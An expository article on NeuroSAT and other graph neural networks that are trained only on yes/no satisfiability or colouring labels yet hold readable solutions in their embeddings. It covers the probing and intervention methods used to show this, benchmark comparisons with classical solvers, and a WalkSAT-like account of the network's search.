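# Neural networks that construct solutions internally while trained only to answer yes or no

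## Deciding whether a solution exists and finding one

Some neural networks are trained only to say whether a problem has a solution, but researchers can find a solution in their activations, the numbers a network computes between input and answer. The best-known case is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues presented in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). They trained it on random logical formulas, each with a single yes/no label for whether any choice of values for its variables makes the formula true. When the trained network answered yes for a formula with 40 variables, they could nearly always use its activations to recover values for all 40 that made the formula true. The result surprised them because the network had learned to search for solutions with no built-in search procedure and only one bit of supervision per formula.

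Interpretability is the study of what networks compute internally, and much of it is motivated by the hope of finding information inside a network that its output does not show. Logical formulas are a good place to test that hope because a solution has an exact definition and anyone can check it.

### Satisfiability and colouring

NeuroSAT's formulas have a fixed shape. Each variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". Selsam and colleagues give this small example:

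(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3)

The left clause is false only when all three variables are false, and the right clause is false only when all three are true. The other six of the eight possible assignments make the whole formula true and are called satisfying assignments. One of them sets x1 to true and the other two variables to false. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one satisfying assignment, and SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

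A formula can be unsatisfiable even when each of its clauses is easy to satisfy alone. Adding (x1 or not x2), (x2 or not x3) and (x3 or not x1) to the example makes it unsatisfiable, because the new clauses all hold only when the three variables are equal, and the original two clauses rule that out.

Graph colouring has the same character. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some pairs of them. A valid colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour; an edge that does is called a conflict. For example, a square with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C can be coloured with three colours: A red, C blue, and B and D green. Two colours are not enough, because A, B and C are all joined to one another. In any three-colouring, B and D must share a colour because each is joined to both A and C, so if an edge is added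 from B to D, three colours are no longer enough. In *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning* (2019), Lemos, Prates and colleagues trained a network to answer yes or no to whether a graph has a valid colouring with a given number of colours.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Both problems have two versions. The decision version is to determine whether a solution exists, and the search version is to find one. Finding a satisfying assignment also settles the decision version, because we can check the assignment by substituting its values and confirming that every clause contains a true literal. A solution that proves a yes answer and is quick to check is called a witness. A no answer has no witness of this kind, because it means that every assignment fails, and no single assignment can show that.

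Finding a witness can take far more computation than checking one. NeuroSAT's test formulas have 40 variables and, on average, almost 200 short clauses. Checking an assignment means going through those clauses once, but there are 2^40 possible assignments, about 1.1 trillion. Good SAT solvers are much faster than an exhaustive search. They solve 40-variable formulas easily and can handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables, but no known method is fast on every formula.

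SAT and colouring with three or more colours are NP-complete. Their solutions are quick to check, and a fast general method for either would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates it with Sudoku, where a full grid takes seconds to check but can be painstaking to fill in. In late November 2026, when the article was written, the question was still publicly open, and most computer scientists expected that no such method exists.

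In theory, the decision and search versions of SAT are closely related. With a perfectly reliable decider, one can find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and asking after each step whether a solution remains. Because this method takes a series of questions, it does not settle whether a decider must hold a solution while it answers a single one.

### How a network arrives at a yes or a no

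NeuroSAT and the colouring network are both graph neural networks, which keep a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each node of a graph. Selsam and colleagues turn a formula into a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. Edges connect each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. The three-variable example becomes a graph with six literal nodes and two clause nodes.

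All literals start with the same embedding, and all clauses start with another. In each iteration, every clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its embedding, and then every literal updates its own using the messages from its clauses and the embedding of its negation. Each message is a vector that a small network computes from the sender's embedding. A literal's embedding reflects only its immediate surroundings after one iteration, but after many it can reflect constraints from all over the formula. At the end, another small network turns each literal's embedding into a number, and the average of these numbers gives the yes or no. All literals share one set of learned weights and all clauses share another, so the same trained network can take formulas of any size and run for any number of iterations.

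The three-variable example exposes a limit of this design. Each of its six literals appears in one three-literal clause, and all six have equivalent positions in the graph. Since they also start with the same embedding, their embeddings stay identical however long the network runs. The network might well output a correct yes, but its embeddings could not contain a satisfying assignment, because x1 and its negation would have the same embedding. Large random formulas almost never have this much symmetry, but the example proves that the network can, in principle, answer yes correctly without constructing a solution.

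Training begins with random weights. The network processes a formula, then a program compares its output with the yes/no label and adjusts all the weights slightly to move the output towards the label. Selsam and colleagues repeated this over millions of formulas, using an ordinary SAT solver to supply the labels. They didn't use the solver's assignments in training, and the measure of error didn't include the value of any particular variable. This is called single-bit supervision. Lemos and colleagues did the same for graph colouring, with nodes for vertices and colours instead of literals and clauses.

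### Readouts, probes and interventions

Such a network outputs only yes or no, so getting a solution from it after training requires a readout, a procedure that turns activations into a candidate solution. NeuroSAT's readout sorts the literal embeddings into two clusters by distance, sets the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, and then tries the reverse. For graph colouring, the readout sorts the vertex embeddings into as many clusters as there are colours.

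A probe is a readout that must itself be trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines it as a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Unlike clustering by distance, a probe needs examples for which the right answer is already known.

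Readouts and probes leave the network as it is. An intervention changes its activations during a run, to see whether the output changes as predicted. One common form erases information. If a linear probe reads some property along a direction w, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes whatever h had along that direction and leaves the rest alone. If the network then does worse at its task, something along w mattered. Another form, activation patching, transplants information: the researcher copies the relevant part of the activations from a run on an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and looks for a shift in the output.

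### Three checks

Showing that a network constructed a solution takes more than extracting one from it. A procedure too weak to solve the problem itself should be able to read the solution from the activations, the solution should be correct, and the network's answer should depend on it.

The readout must be weak because a strong one could find the solution itself. Suppose a network does nothing except copy the formula into its activations. A researcher who used a complete SAT solver as the readout would still get perfect assignments, even though the network had solved nothing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) states more generally that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

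They also measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random tag. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could do well on them only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was much better at memorising random tags, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is encoded in the activations and one that is merely computable from them. They recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random activations.

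By this standard NeuroSAT's readout is very weak. The clustering doesn't use the clauses, so it can't work out which assignments would satisfy them. It produces two candidates, and two random guesses would almost never satisfy 200 clauses. When one of the candidates satisfies them all, the information must have come from the embeddings.

Correctness is the easy check here, because a satisfying assignment itself proves that the formula is satisfiable, so nobody has to trust the readout or know the solution beforehand. But the assignment must satisfy every clause. Selsam and colleagues built their unsatisfiable formulas by adding clauses one at a time until no satisfying assignment remained, so each has an assignment that satisfies all its clauses except the last. An assignment that satisfies 199 of 200 clauses is therefore no evidence that the formula is satisfiable. Similarly, a colouring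 with a single conflict is no evidence that a valid colouring exists.

It is harder to establish that the network's answer depends on the solution. The activations could contain a correct solution as a by-product while the network bases its yes or no on something else, such as rough statistics of the formula. In experiments on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encoded linguistic properties incidentally, and that smaller networks did so less while performing their main task about as well. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm. For NeuroSAT, this would mean disrupting the assignment in the embeddings and checking whether the network stops answering yes, since a yes and a readable assignment could usually appear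 together even if the answer didn't depend on the assignment.

A failed intervention is difficult to interpret, though. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet transplanting the activations at any single position never carried the task over to another prompt. Transplanting them at nearly all positions together did. The model was using the information, but it was spread so widely that a change in one place had no effect. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure can fail for similar reasons, since a network may keep a second copy of what the researcher removed or reach its output by another route. In NeuroSAT, an assignment to 40 variables is spread over the embeddings of 80 literals, so altering one or two of them and seeing no change would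 prove little.

A successful intervention can also mislead if the tool behind it is too powerful. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, then check that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their maps even achieved 100% agreement between untrained language models with random weights and an algorithm for a simple sentence-completion task. An intervention is therefore good evidence of dependence only when its map is simple, for the same reason that a readout has to be weak.

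## NeuroSAT: trained to say yes or no, read for assignments

NeuroSAT outputs one number for each formula, and the sign of that number gives its yes-or-no answer. Selsam and colleagues found satisfying assignments in the embeddings from which the network computes this number. They chose the training formulas so that simple statistics would not reveal whether a formula was satisfiable.

### From formula to vote

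The network takes in a formula as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each clause and a column for each literal. Selsam (2019), in *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*, his Stanford dissertation, gives this example:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (x1 or not x2 or not x3)

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | not x1 | not x2 | not x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

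Each 1 is an edge of the literal-clause graph. Call this table G, and stack the embeddings, each a list of 128 numbers, into two matrices: C for the clauses and L for the literals. One iteration then consists of two updates:

C ← C_update(C, G · L_msg(L))

L ← L_update(L, Gᵀ · C_msg(C), Flip(L))

L_msg and C_msg are small networks that turn embeddings into messages. Multiplying by G adds up the messages from each clause's literals, so clause 2 gets the sum of the messages from the literals x1, not x2 and not x3. Multiplying by the transposed table Gᵀ adds up the messages from the clauses each literal appears in, so x1 gets the sum of the messages from both clauses, and not x1 gets zero because it appears in neither. Flip swaps each literal's row with the row of its negation, so every literal can also use its negation's embedding. C_update and L_update are LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry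 a memory from one step to the next, so each node has a memory vector alongside its embedding.

The small network that turns each literal's final embedding into a number is L_vote, and the number is the literal's vote. A formula with n variables has 2n votes, with average y. The network's probability for yes is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

and the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

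Let the label t be 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one. The derivative of the loss with respect to any single vote is (p − t) / 2n, which is the same for every literal. The label therefore pushes the votes of x1 and not x1 in the same direction by the same amount, and it gives no information about which of the two should be true. Any difference between their votes has to come from the formula, through the messages.

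The design also guarantees that reordering the clauses, renaming the variables, or swapping x1 with not x1 throughout the formula won't change the network's answer. These changes only rearrange the rows and columns of G, and they don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable.

Averaging the votes can give the wrong answer, though. A formula may consist of a large satisfiable part and a small unsatisfiable part that share no variables. The whole formula is then unsatisfiable, but no messages pass between the parts, and the many votes from the large part can outweigh the few from the small one. Using the lowest vote instead of the average would avoid this, but Selsam found such a network harder to train. Repeating a clause makes no logical difference, but it can also change the output because the clause's message then counts twice. Simple preprocessing fixes both problems.

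### Pairs that differ in one literal

Random formulas with more clauses per variable are less likely to be satisfiable, so on many collections of formulas a network could predict satisfiability well by counting clauses, without solving anything. Selsam and colleagues removed this kind of shortcut by generating formulas in pairs.

The generator makes the unsatisfiable formula by adding random clauses until no satisfying assignment remains. For each clause, it draws a length averaging a little over four literals, picks that many different variables, and negates each with probability one half. It checks the formula with MiniSat, an ordinary SAT solver, after every addition. Negating one literal in the last clause then gives the satisfiable formula.

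A small case explains why the last step always works. Take these four clauses:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (x1 or not x2) and (x2 or not x3)

All four clauses are true exactly when x1 is true and x3 is false, and x2 can have either value. Adding (x3 or not x1) makes the formula unsatisfiable, because both literals of the new clause are false in both remaining assignments. Any clause that eliminates the last satisfying assignments must likewise have only false literals in each of them, so negating any one of its literals makes the clause true in all of them. Here, negating x3 gives (not x3 or not x1), and both assignments satisfy the resulting formula.

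The two formulas in a pair have the same variables, number of clauses and clause lengths. They differ in a single literal, so in the graph one edge moves from that literal to its negation. At 40 variables, that is one literal out of roughly a thousand. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and an LSTM that read the clauses as plain lists never did better, even on its training set. The formulas are easy for MiniSat but not trivial, since it backtracks almost ten times and makes over a hundred elementary deductions per formula on average.

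Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running it for 26 iterations on each. The pairing keeps the network from telling formulas apart by crude statistics, but it doesn't prove that the network must find an assignment to do well. Some subtler pattern in the signs of the literals might also separate the two members of a pair, at least some of the time, so finding out what the network does requires looking inside it.

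### A weak no, then a sudden yes

The researchers applied L_vote after every iteration, not just the last, which let them follow the votes through a run. On a satisfiable formula with 20 variables, almost every literal cast a weak vote for no during the early iterations. A few scattered literals then switched to yes, too few to affect the average. Then all the literals suddenly switched to a strong yes, after which the votes settled and the network stopped changing.

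Every satisfiable formula that NeuroSAT classified correctly seemed to go through this switch. When it answered no, the votes stayed weakly negative for as long as it ran. It rarely answered yes for an unsatisfiable formula. Selsam and colleagues concluded that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and answers yes only once it has found one. Later studies, including *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), examined the procedure it uses to search.

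The difference in confidence is weaker evidence for this than it looks, and the embeddings provide better evidence. On formulas with 40 variables, the trained network answered yes for 73% of the satisfiable ones and no for 96% of the unsatisfiable ones. In a balanced set of 200, that makes 123 no answers, of which 27 are wrong. If the network can't distinguish those 27 formulas from the other 96, it minimizes the loss by giving all 123 a 22% probability of yes, which corresponds to a mildly negative y of about −1.3. Any detector that misses a quarter of the satisfiable formulas and rarely answers yes for unsatisfiable ones would learn to give weak noes and strong yeses, whether or not it constructed assignments.

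### Reading the assignment

After the votes for the 20-variable formula settled, most variables had one literal with a clearly stronger vote than the other. The votes seemed to encode one bit per variable. For this formula the bits gave a satisfying assignment, though in other runs they often didn't.

The embeddings were a much more reliable guide to the assignment than the votes. Selsam and colleagues projected them from 128 dimensions to two, using the directions in which they varied most, and coloured each literal according to its value in the assignment the network eventually found. In a run on a formula with 40 variables, the true and false literals were mixed together until the network switched to yes, when they separated into two clusters. Similar clusters appeared almost every time the network answered yes. The votes reproduce the assignment only when L_vote preserves the gap between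 the clusters, and nothing in the training requires it to. The network's output layer therefore discards much of the information that makes NeuroSAT a solver. Selsam recalls that the behaviour puzzled him for several months before his advisers helped him design the experiments that explained it.

The readout starts with k-means, a standard clustering method, which finds two centres, Δ1 and Δ2, such that each centre is the average of the embeddings nearest to it. It then looks at each variable's two literals together. Writing x and x̄ for the embeddings of a variable and its negation, it checks whether

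‖x − Δ1‖² + ‖x̄ − Δ2‖² < ‖x − Δ2‖² + ‖x̄ − Δ1‖²

The left side is small when x lies near the first centre and x̄ near the second, and the right side is small when the two are swapped. Variables that pass the test form one group and the rest form another. The readout tries both ways of labelling the groups true and false. Because the rule compares the pair as a whole, a variable and its negation always get opposite values, even if both embeddings lie nearer the same centre.

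Here is a made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings, for the satisfiable member of the small pair above:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (x1 or not x2) and (x2 or not x3) and (not x3 or not x1)

Suppose the network ends with the embeddings in the table. The points (4, 3), (5, 4) and (3, 5) form one cluster, with centre Δ1 = (4, 4), and the other three form another, with centre Δ2 = (1, 1).

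| Variable | Embedding of x | Embedding of not x | Left side | Right side | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 13 + 25 = 38 | Yes |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (5, 4) | 25 + 25 = 50 | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| x3 | (2, 2) | (3, 5) | 8 + 20 = 28 | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |

The first candidate, with x1 true and x2 and x3 false, satisfies all five clauses. The second, with x1 false and x2 and x3 true, fails the clause (x1 or not x2). The readout needed the formula only to check these candidates.

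### How often a yes comes with an assignment

Selsam and colleagues report 85% accuracy on test formulas with 40 variables, and the readout recovered a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable ones. For a balanced set of 200 formulas, their percentages give these counts:

| | Network answers yes | Network answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 100 satisfiable formulas | 73 | 27 |
| 100 unsatisfiable formulas | 4 | 96 |

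If the readout succeeds only on formulas for which the network answers yes, then about 70 of the 77 yes answers, or 91%, come with a satisfying assignment. Of the other seven, four are wrong because the formulas are unsatisfiable, and three are correct but have no readable solution.

The assumption is plausible because the clusters appear when the network switches its answer to yes, but the published percentages don't confirm it. If the readout sometimes succeeded while the network was still answering no, fewer than 70 of the yes answers would have an assignment.

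One could also ignore the network's answer and call a formula satisfiable only when the readout finds an assignment. That rule would be right about all the unsatisfiable formulas and 70% of the satisfiable ones, which is again 85% overall. At this size, then, the network's yes/no output is no more accurate than this rule, as one would expect if the output depended on the assignments in the embeddings. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers observed the embeddings during normal runs and didn't alter them to see whether the answer changed.

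### Longer runs, larger formulas, other problems

NeuroSAT fails to solve 30% of satisfiable formulas, but many of these only need more iterations. Selsam shows a run on a 40-variable formula in which the network had found no solution after 26 iterations and went through the usual switch at around iteration 150. After 1,000 iterations, the network had solved almost all the satisfiable formulas of this size. A no from NeuroSAT is therefore closer to "no solution found yet" than to "no solution exists".

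Extra iterations also help with larger formulas. Selsam and colleagues tested the same network, without further training, on formulas with 200 variables, which have 2^160 times as many possible assignments as the largest ones in training. The network solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas with 26 iterations and 25% with four times as many, but the success rate levels off well below 100% as the iterations increase. A formula counted as solved only if the readout produced an assignment that satisfied every clause, so guessing yes correctly was not enough. The successes are also hard to explain as memorised patterns, because the network never trained on anything near this size and its success depends on how long it runs.

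A third test used formulas that didn't come from the random generator at all. The researchers generated 600 small graphs, 100 from each of six random graph models, with an average of ten vertices and 17 edges. For each graph they posed twelve questions of four kinds:

- whether it has a valid colouring with k colours
- whether it contains a clique of k vertices, all joined to one another
- whether it has a dominating set, meaning k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them
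- whether it has a vertex cover, meaning k vertices that between them touch every edge

They encoded all 7,200 questions as formulas and kept the 4,888 that were satisfiable. These had, on average, over 2.5 times as many clauses as the 40-variable test formulas, and their structure was much more regular. After 512 iterations, the readout found satisfying assignments for 85% of them.

The researchers also ran survey propagation, the standard hand-designed method that solves formulas by passing messages between literals and clauses. On its own, it didn't find a satisfying assignment for any of the 4,888 problems. The researchers inferred that NeuroSAT had learned a different algorithm and not just an approximation of this one. That inference is reasonable, but survey propagation's failure is little evidence of how good NeuroSAT is. Survey propagation assumes that the formula's graph has few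 short loops, and Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, note that it has trouble converging on small formulas for this reason. MiniSat had already determined whether each of the 7,200 original problems was satisfiable when the researchers were selecting the satisfiable ones. Since they left out the unsatisfiable formulas, the test doesn't measure how often NeuroSAT would wrongly answer yes on problems of this kind.

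### Are yes/no labels a good way to train a solver?

In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) compared training on yes/no labels with two methods that aim for assignments more directly. They generated 25,000 pairs the same way Selsam and colleagues did, with up to 40 variables, and tested on formulas with exactly 40.

One of the direct methods trains the network to reproduce a satisfying assignment that a solver has found beforehand. The other, which they call unsupervised, uses no labels and computes the loss from the formula itself. The network outputs a probability for each variable of being true, say p1 for x1 and p2 for x2. The clause (x1 or not x2) is false only if x1 is false and x2 is true, so its score is

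1 − (1 − p1) · p2

The loss adds up minus the logarithm of the score over all clauses, and it reaches its minimum only at a satisfying assignment.

They tried each method on four network designs. The two literal-clause designs have a node for every literal, as in NeuroSAT. The two variable-clause designs have one node per variable and mark each edge as positive or negative. One design of each kind uses LSTM updates, and the other uses a simpler recurrent network (RNN). The networks trained on yes/no labels don't output assignments, so the researchers clustered their embeddings to get them. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas solved.

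| Design | Yes/no labels | Assignment labels | Unsupervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal-clause, LSTM (as in NeuroSAT) | 59.2 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Literal-clause, RNN | training failed | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Variable-clause, LSTM | 52.2 | 66.4 | 56.4 |
| Variable-clause, RNN | 56.6 | 68.8 | 51.6 |

With NeuroSAT's own design, training on a single yes/no label per formula worked about as well as training on a complete assignment. The results differed by 2.4 points, but the comparison isn't quite even. Only the networks with yes/no labels had a curriculum, which began with five variables and added two at a time as accuracy improved. The others didn't need one. With variable-clause designs, assignment labels were clearly better, by 12 to 14 points, so the table doesn't support a general preference for yes/no labels. It does confirm, with newly trained networks and in three of the four designs,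 that assignments become readable even when the training data contains none.

A network can learn no more from 40 correct values than from one bit, partly because most formulas have several solutions. In the made-up example above, x2 can be true or false. If the training label sets it to true, the loss penalises a network that sets it to false, although both assignments are correct. Mojžíšek and colleagues found a median of seven solutions per formula in their training range of up to 40 variables. When they replaced the fixed label with whichever solution was closest to the network's current output, and trained only on satisfiable formulas, the variable-clause RNN rose from 68.2% to 76%.

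In *NSNet*, Li and Si (2022) had found the same problem with NeuroSAT's architecture. They trained it either on one assignment per formula or on the average over all satisfying assignments. In the example, that average is 1 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0 for x3. Rounding the network's output solved 49.1% of the test formulas after training on averages, compared with 41.1% after training on single assignments. A yes/no label doesn't have this problem, because it is the same whichever solution the network finds.

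The 2025 comparison also shows that a correct yes does not always come with a readable assignment. The literal-clause LSTM had 83.9% accuracy on the yes/no question, with half the test formulas satisfiable. Even if it made no mistakes on the unsatisfiable half, it must have answered yes for at least 67.8% of the satisfiable half. Clustering recovered assignments for only 59.2% of the satisfiable formulas. So at least one in eight of its correct yes answers came without a readable assignment, compared with about one in 25 for the original NeuroSAT if its readout succeeds only after a yes. For the variable-clause LSTM, the same calculation gives at least 18%. The clustering may have missed assignments that were there, or these networks may sometimes have answered yes on other grounds. The percentages are compatible with either, but they are a reason not to assume that every network trained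 this way has readable assignments for its yes answers as often as the original NeuroSAT.

Changing the labels can also change what the network learns to do. Selsam and colleagues briefly describe an experiment in which they trained the same architecture to predict, for each literal, whether any satisfying assignment makes it true. The network predicted this accurately and made reasonable predictions within a few iterations, but it produced both false positives and false negatives, and the researchers saw no sudden switch. They also trained a version on formulas with small built-in contradictions, and it learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for assignments.

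### Against classical solvers

NeuroSAT was never competitive as a practical solver, and Selsam and colleagues said so from the start. The 2026 benchmark by Skenderi and colleagues measures how far such networks still lag behind classical methods on random problems. None of the networks in it were trained on yes/no labels, so it tests NeuroSAT's architecture but not the network that Selsam and colleagues studied. Skenderi and colleagues trained one version of that architecture on assignment labels and another with the unsupervised loss. The version trained on assignment labels did so much worse that they dropped it from the main comparison. This agrees with the direction, though not the size, of the 2025 result for the same design.

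The benchmark uses formulas in which every clause has exactly three literals (3-SAT) or exactly four (4-SAT). Large random 3-SAT formulas are almost always satisfiable when the ratio of clauses to variables is below about 4.27, and almost never when it is above. For 4-SAT the threshold is about 9.93. Solutions are hardest to find just below the threshold. The networks trained on formulas with up to 256 variables, and in testing they ran for twice as many iterations as the formula had variables.

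The table shows the percentage of satisfiable formulas that each method solved. QuerySAT is a later network that proposes an assignment at every step and uses the resulting loss as feedback. Simulated annealing changes variables at random and accepts fewer harmful changes over time. Focused Metropolis Search repeatedly picks a random unsatisfied clause and a random variable in it. It flips the variable if that reduces the number of unsatisfied clauses, and occasionally if it doesn't.

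| Method | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT's architecture | 84.5 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 60.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 | 95.3 | 81.3 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

These percentages may slightly overstate how well Focused Metropolis Search did, because the researchers counted a formula as satisfiable if any of their methods solved it, and extra-long runs of that method identified most of the satisfiable formulas. But that can't account for a gap of more than 80 points on the larger 4-SAT formulas.

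Skenderi and colleagues also estimated the ratio up to which each method would keep working as formulas become very large. For 3-SAT, they estimated 3.8 for NeuroSAT's architecture and 4.2 for Focused Metropolis Search. For 4-SAT, they estimated at most about 8.1 for NeuroSAT's architecture and 9.8 for Focused Metropolis Search. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, the network took 14.6 seconds on average, while Focused Metropolis Search, a classical method that needs no training, took 1.8 seconds. Earlier studies had mostly tested neural solvers on 3-SAT, where the differences are smallest.

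By 2019, Selsam saw no way for a network like NeuroSAT to beat the best solvers by itself, so he used the architecture to assist them. He and Nikolaj Bjørner trained a simplified version to predict which variables help make a formula unsatisfiable, and modified existing solvers to try those variables first. On the problems from the 2018 SAT competition, the modified MiniSat solved 10% more than the original within the standard time limit of 5,000 seconds, and a modified version of Glucose, a stronger solver, solved 11% more. The network in these hybrids runs for only four iterations at a time and is trained on a label for every variable. The solver, rather than the network, searches for an assignment.

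## What procedure NeuroSAT runs between input and answer

In 2018, Selsam and colleagues suggested that networks like NeuroSAT find assignments by learning local search, which keeps a complete candidate assignment and repeatedly changes some of its values to satisfy more clauses. Most practical solvers instead use backtracking search, which fixes variables one at a time and undoes choices that lead to a contradiction. Later researchers tracked the embeddings across iterations to find out what the network had actually learned.

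### A candidate assignment from the first iteration

*Concept Learning in the Wild*, by Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 iterations on satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 500 to 2,000 variables, far more than the 40 it had seen in training. One set of formulas was sparse, with a density (clauses per variable) of at most 1.6, and another was dense, with 3.75 to 4.25. A third set, the "planted" formulas, had densities from 4.5 to 15.5, above the satisfiability threshold. The researchers made these by choosing an assignment first and then drawing only random clauses that it satisfies.

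Each embedding has 128 numbers, but the embeddings vary almost entirely along two directions, which account for about 90% and 8% of the variance, averaged over formulas and iterations. A variable and its negation usually have coordinates of opposite sign along the main direction, so treating literals with positive coordinates as true gives an assignment. The assignment is contradictory for variables whose two literals have the same sign. On average over a run, these made up 2% of the variables in planted formulas, 3% in dense ones and 7% in sparse ones. Sparse formulas have more because many of their variables appear only negated or only unnegated, so no clause constrains the other literal's embedding.

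This assignment is readable after one iteration and is exactly a majority vote at that point. The network sets a variable to true if it appears more often plain than negated, and to false if it appears more often negated. Many hand-designed solvers start the same way.

The architecture explains most of this. All literals start with the same embedding, so when every clause has three literals, all clauses have the same embedding after their first update. Each literal then receives the same message from every clause it appears in, so its embedding can reflect only the number of those clauses. The network only had to learn that a higher count should push a literal towards true. The agreement with majority voting is therefore a good check that z encodes an assignment, but weak evidence that the network learned a sophisticated heuristic.

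### Support, and one step of WalkSAT

What happens after the first iteration depends on a quantity called support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause, and the variable's support is the number of such clauses. Take the small formula from the previous section, with x1 false, x2 true and x3 false:

| Clause | True literals | Supporting variable |
|---|---|---|
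| (x1 or x2 or x3) | x2 | x2 |
| (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) | not x1, not x3 | none |
| (x1 or not x2) | none | none (unsatisfied) |
| (x2 or not x3) | x2, not x3 | none |
| (not x3 or not x1) | not x3, not x1 | none |

Here x2 has support 1, and x1 and x3 have support 0. Flipping a variable (changing its value) makes exactly the clauses it supports unsatisfied, so its support is the number of satisfied clauses lost by flipping it.

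WalkSAT is a classical local search method that starts from a random assignment. At each step it picks a random unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables, which always satisfies that clause. The simplest version chooses the variable at random, but some versions usually choose the one with the least support. In the example, the only unsatisfied clause is (x1 or not x2). Flipping x2 would satisfy it but break (x1 or x2 or x3), while flipping x1 satisfies all five clauses.

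Shoham and colleagues found that NeuroSAT's embeddings track support, the number of clauses that a variable alone makes true. The clause embeddings reflect how many of a clause's literals are true. In dense formulas, 89% of the clauses with exactly one true literal fell on the same side of zero along the main direction. For literals, z is farther from zero when the variable has more support. In successful runs on dense formulas, 81% of the variables with no support had a z between −1.5 and 1.5, and 76% of those with support 1 had a z between 1.6 and 2.8 away from zero. The range was 2.4 to 3.0 for support 2 and 2.6 to 3.2 for support 3. These last two ranges overlap too much for the network to be keeping an exact count. It mainly separates variables that it can flip without making many clauses false from those it can't.

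### From many flips to a few

In the first 30 iterations, NeuroSAT flips tens of variables at a time on these large formulas. After that it flips fewer than two per iteration on average, and only the embeddings of literals with z between −2 and 2 change. The less support a variable has, the more often it flips. The researchers therefore describe the later iterations as a variant of WalkSAT. Unlike WalkSAT, NeuroSAT makes no random choices, so it always makes the same flips on the same formula.

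They make no claim about what guides the first 30 iterations, even though the assignment moves closer to a satisfying one during that time. This is a large gap, because the 26 iterations used in training were enough to solve most satisfiable 40-variable formulas. Training therefore directly shaped only the earlier, less understood phase. The WalkSAT-like phase occurs mostly on larger or harder formulas, when the network runs for longer than it did in training.

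Shoham and colleagues also used their findings to modify WalkSAT. Two thirds of the time, their version flips a random variable that has support 0 and appears in an unsatisfied clause. The rest of the time, it flips a variable with support 1. On 40 formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, it converged about 1.5 times faster than ordinary WalkSAT, and it also beat an existing variant that flips variables with support 0 whenever it can. NeuroSAT needed the fewest iterations of all, although each of its iterations takes much more computation than a flip. The result suggests that it helps to occasionally make a flip that breaks a satisfied clause. It is weaker evidence that NeuroSAT does the same, since a rule inspired by a network can work well without describing the network correctly.

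### Failed runs and frozen variables

NeuroSAT solved every random formula with a density of 3.8 or below, but only 43% of those with a density of 4.25, just under the threshold. It solved all the planted formulas, even at much higher densities.

In failed runs, support was harder to read from the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of variables in dense formulas whose z fell in the usual range for their support. At the end of a near miss, about 1% of the variables differed from a satisfying assignment, while more than 10% differed at the end of a distant failure.

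| Support | Successful runs | Near misses | Distant failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 60 | 43 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 54 |
| 3 | 92 | 76 | 61 |

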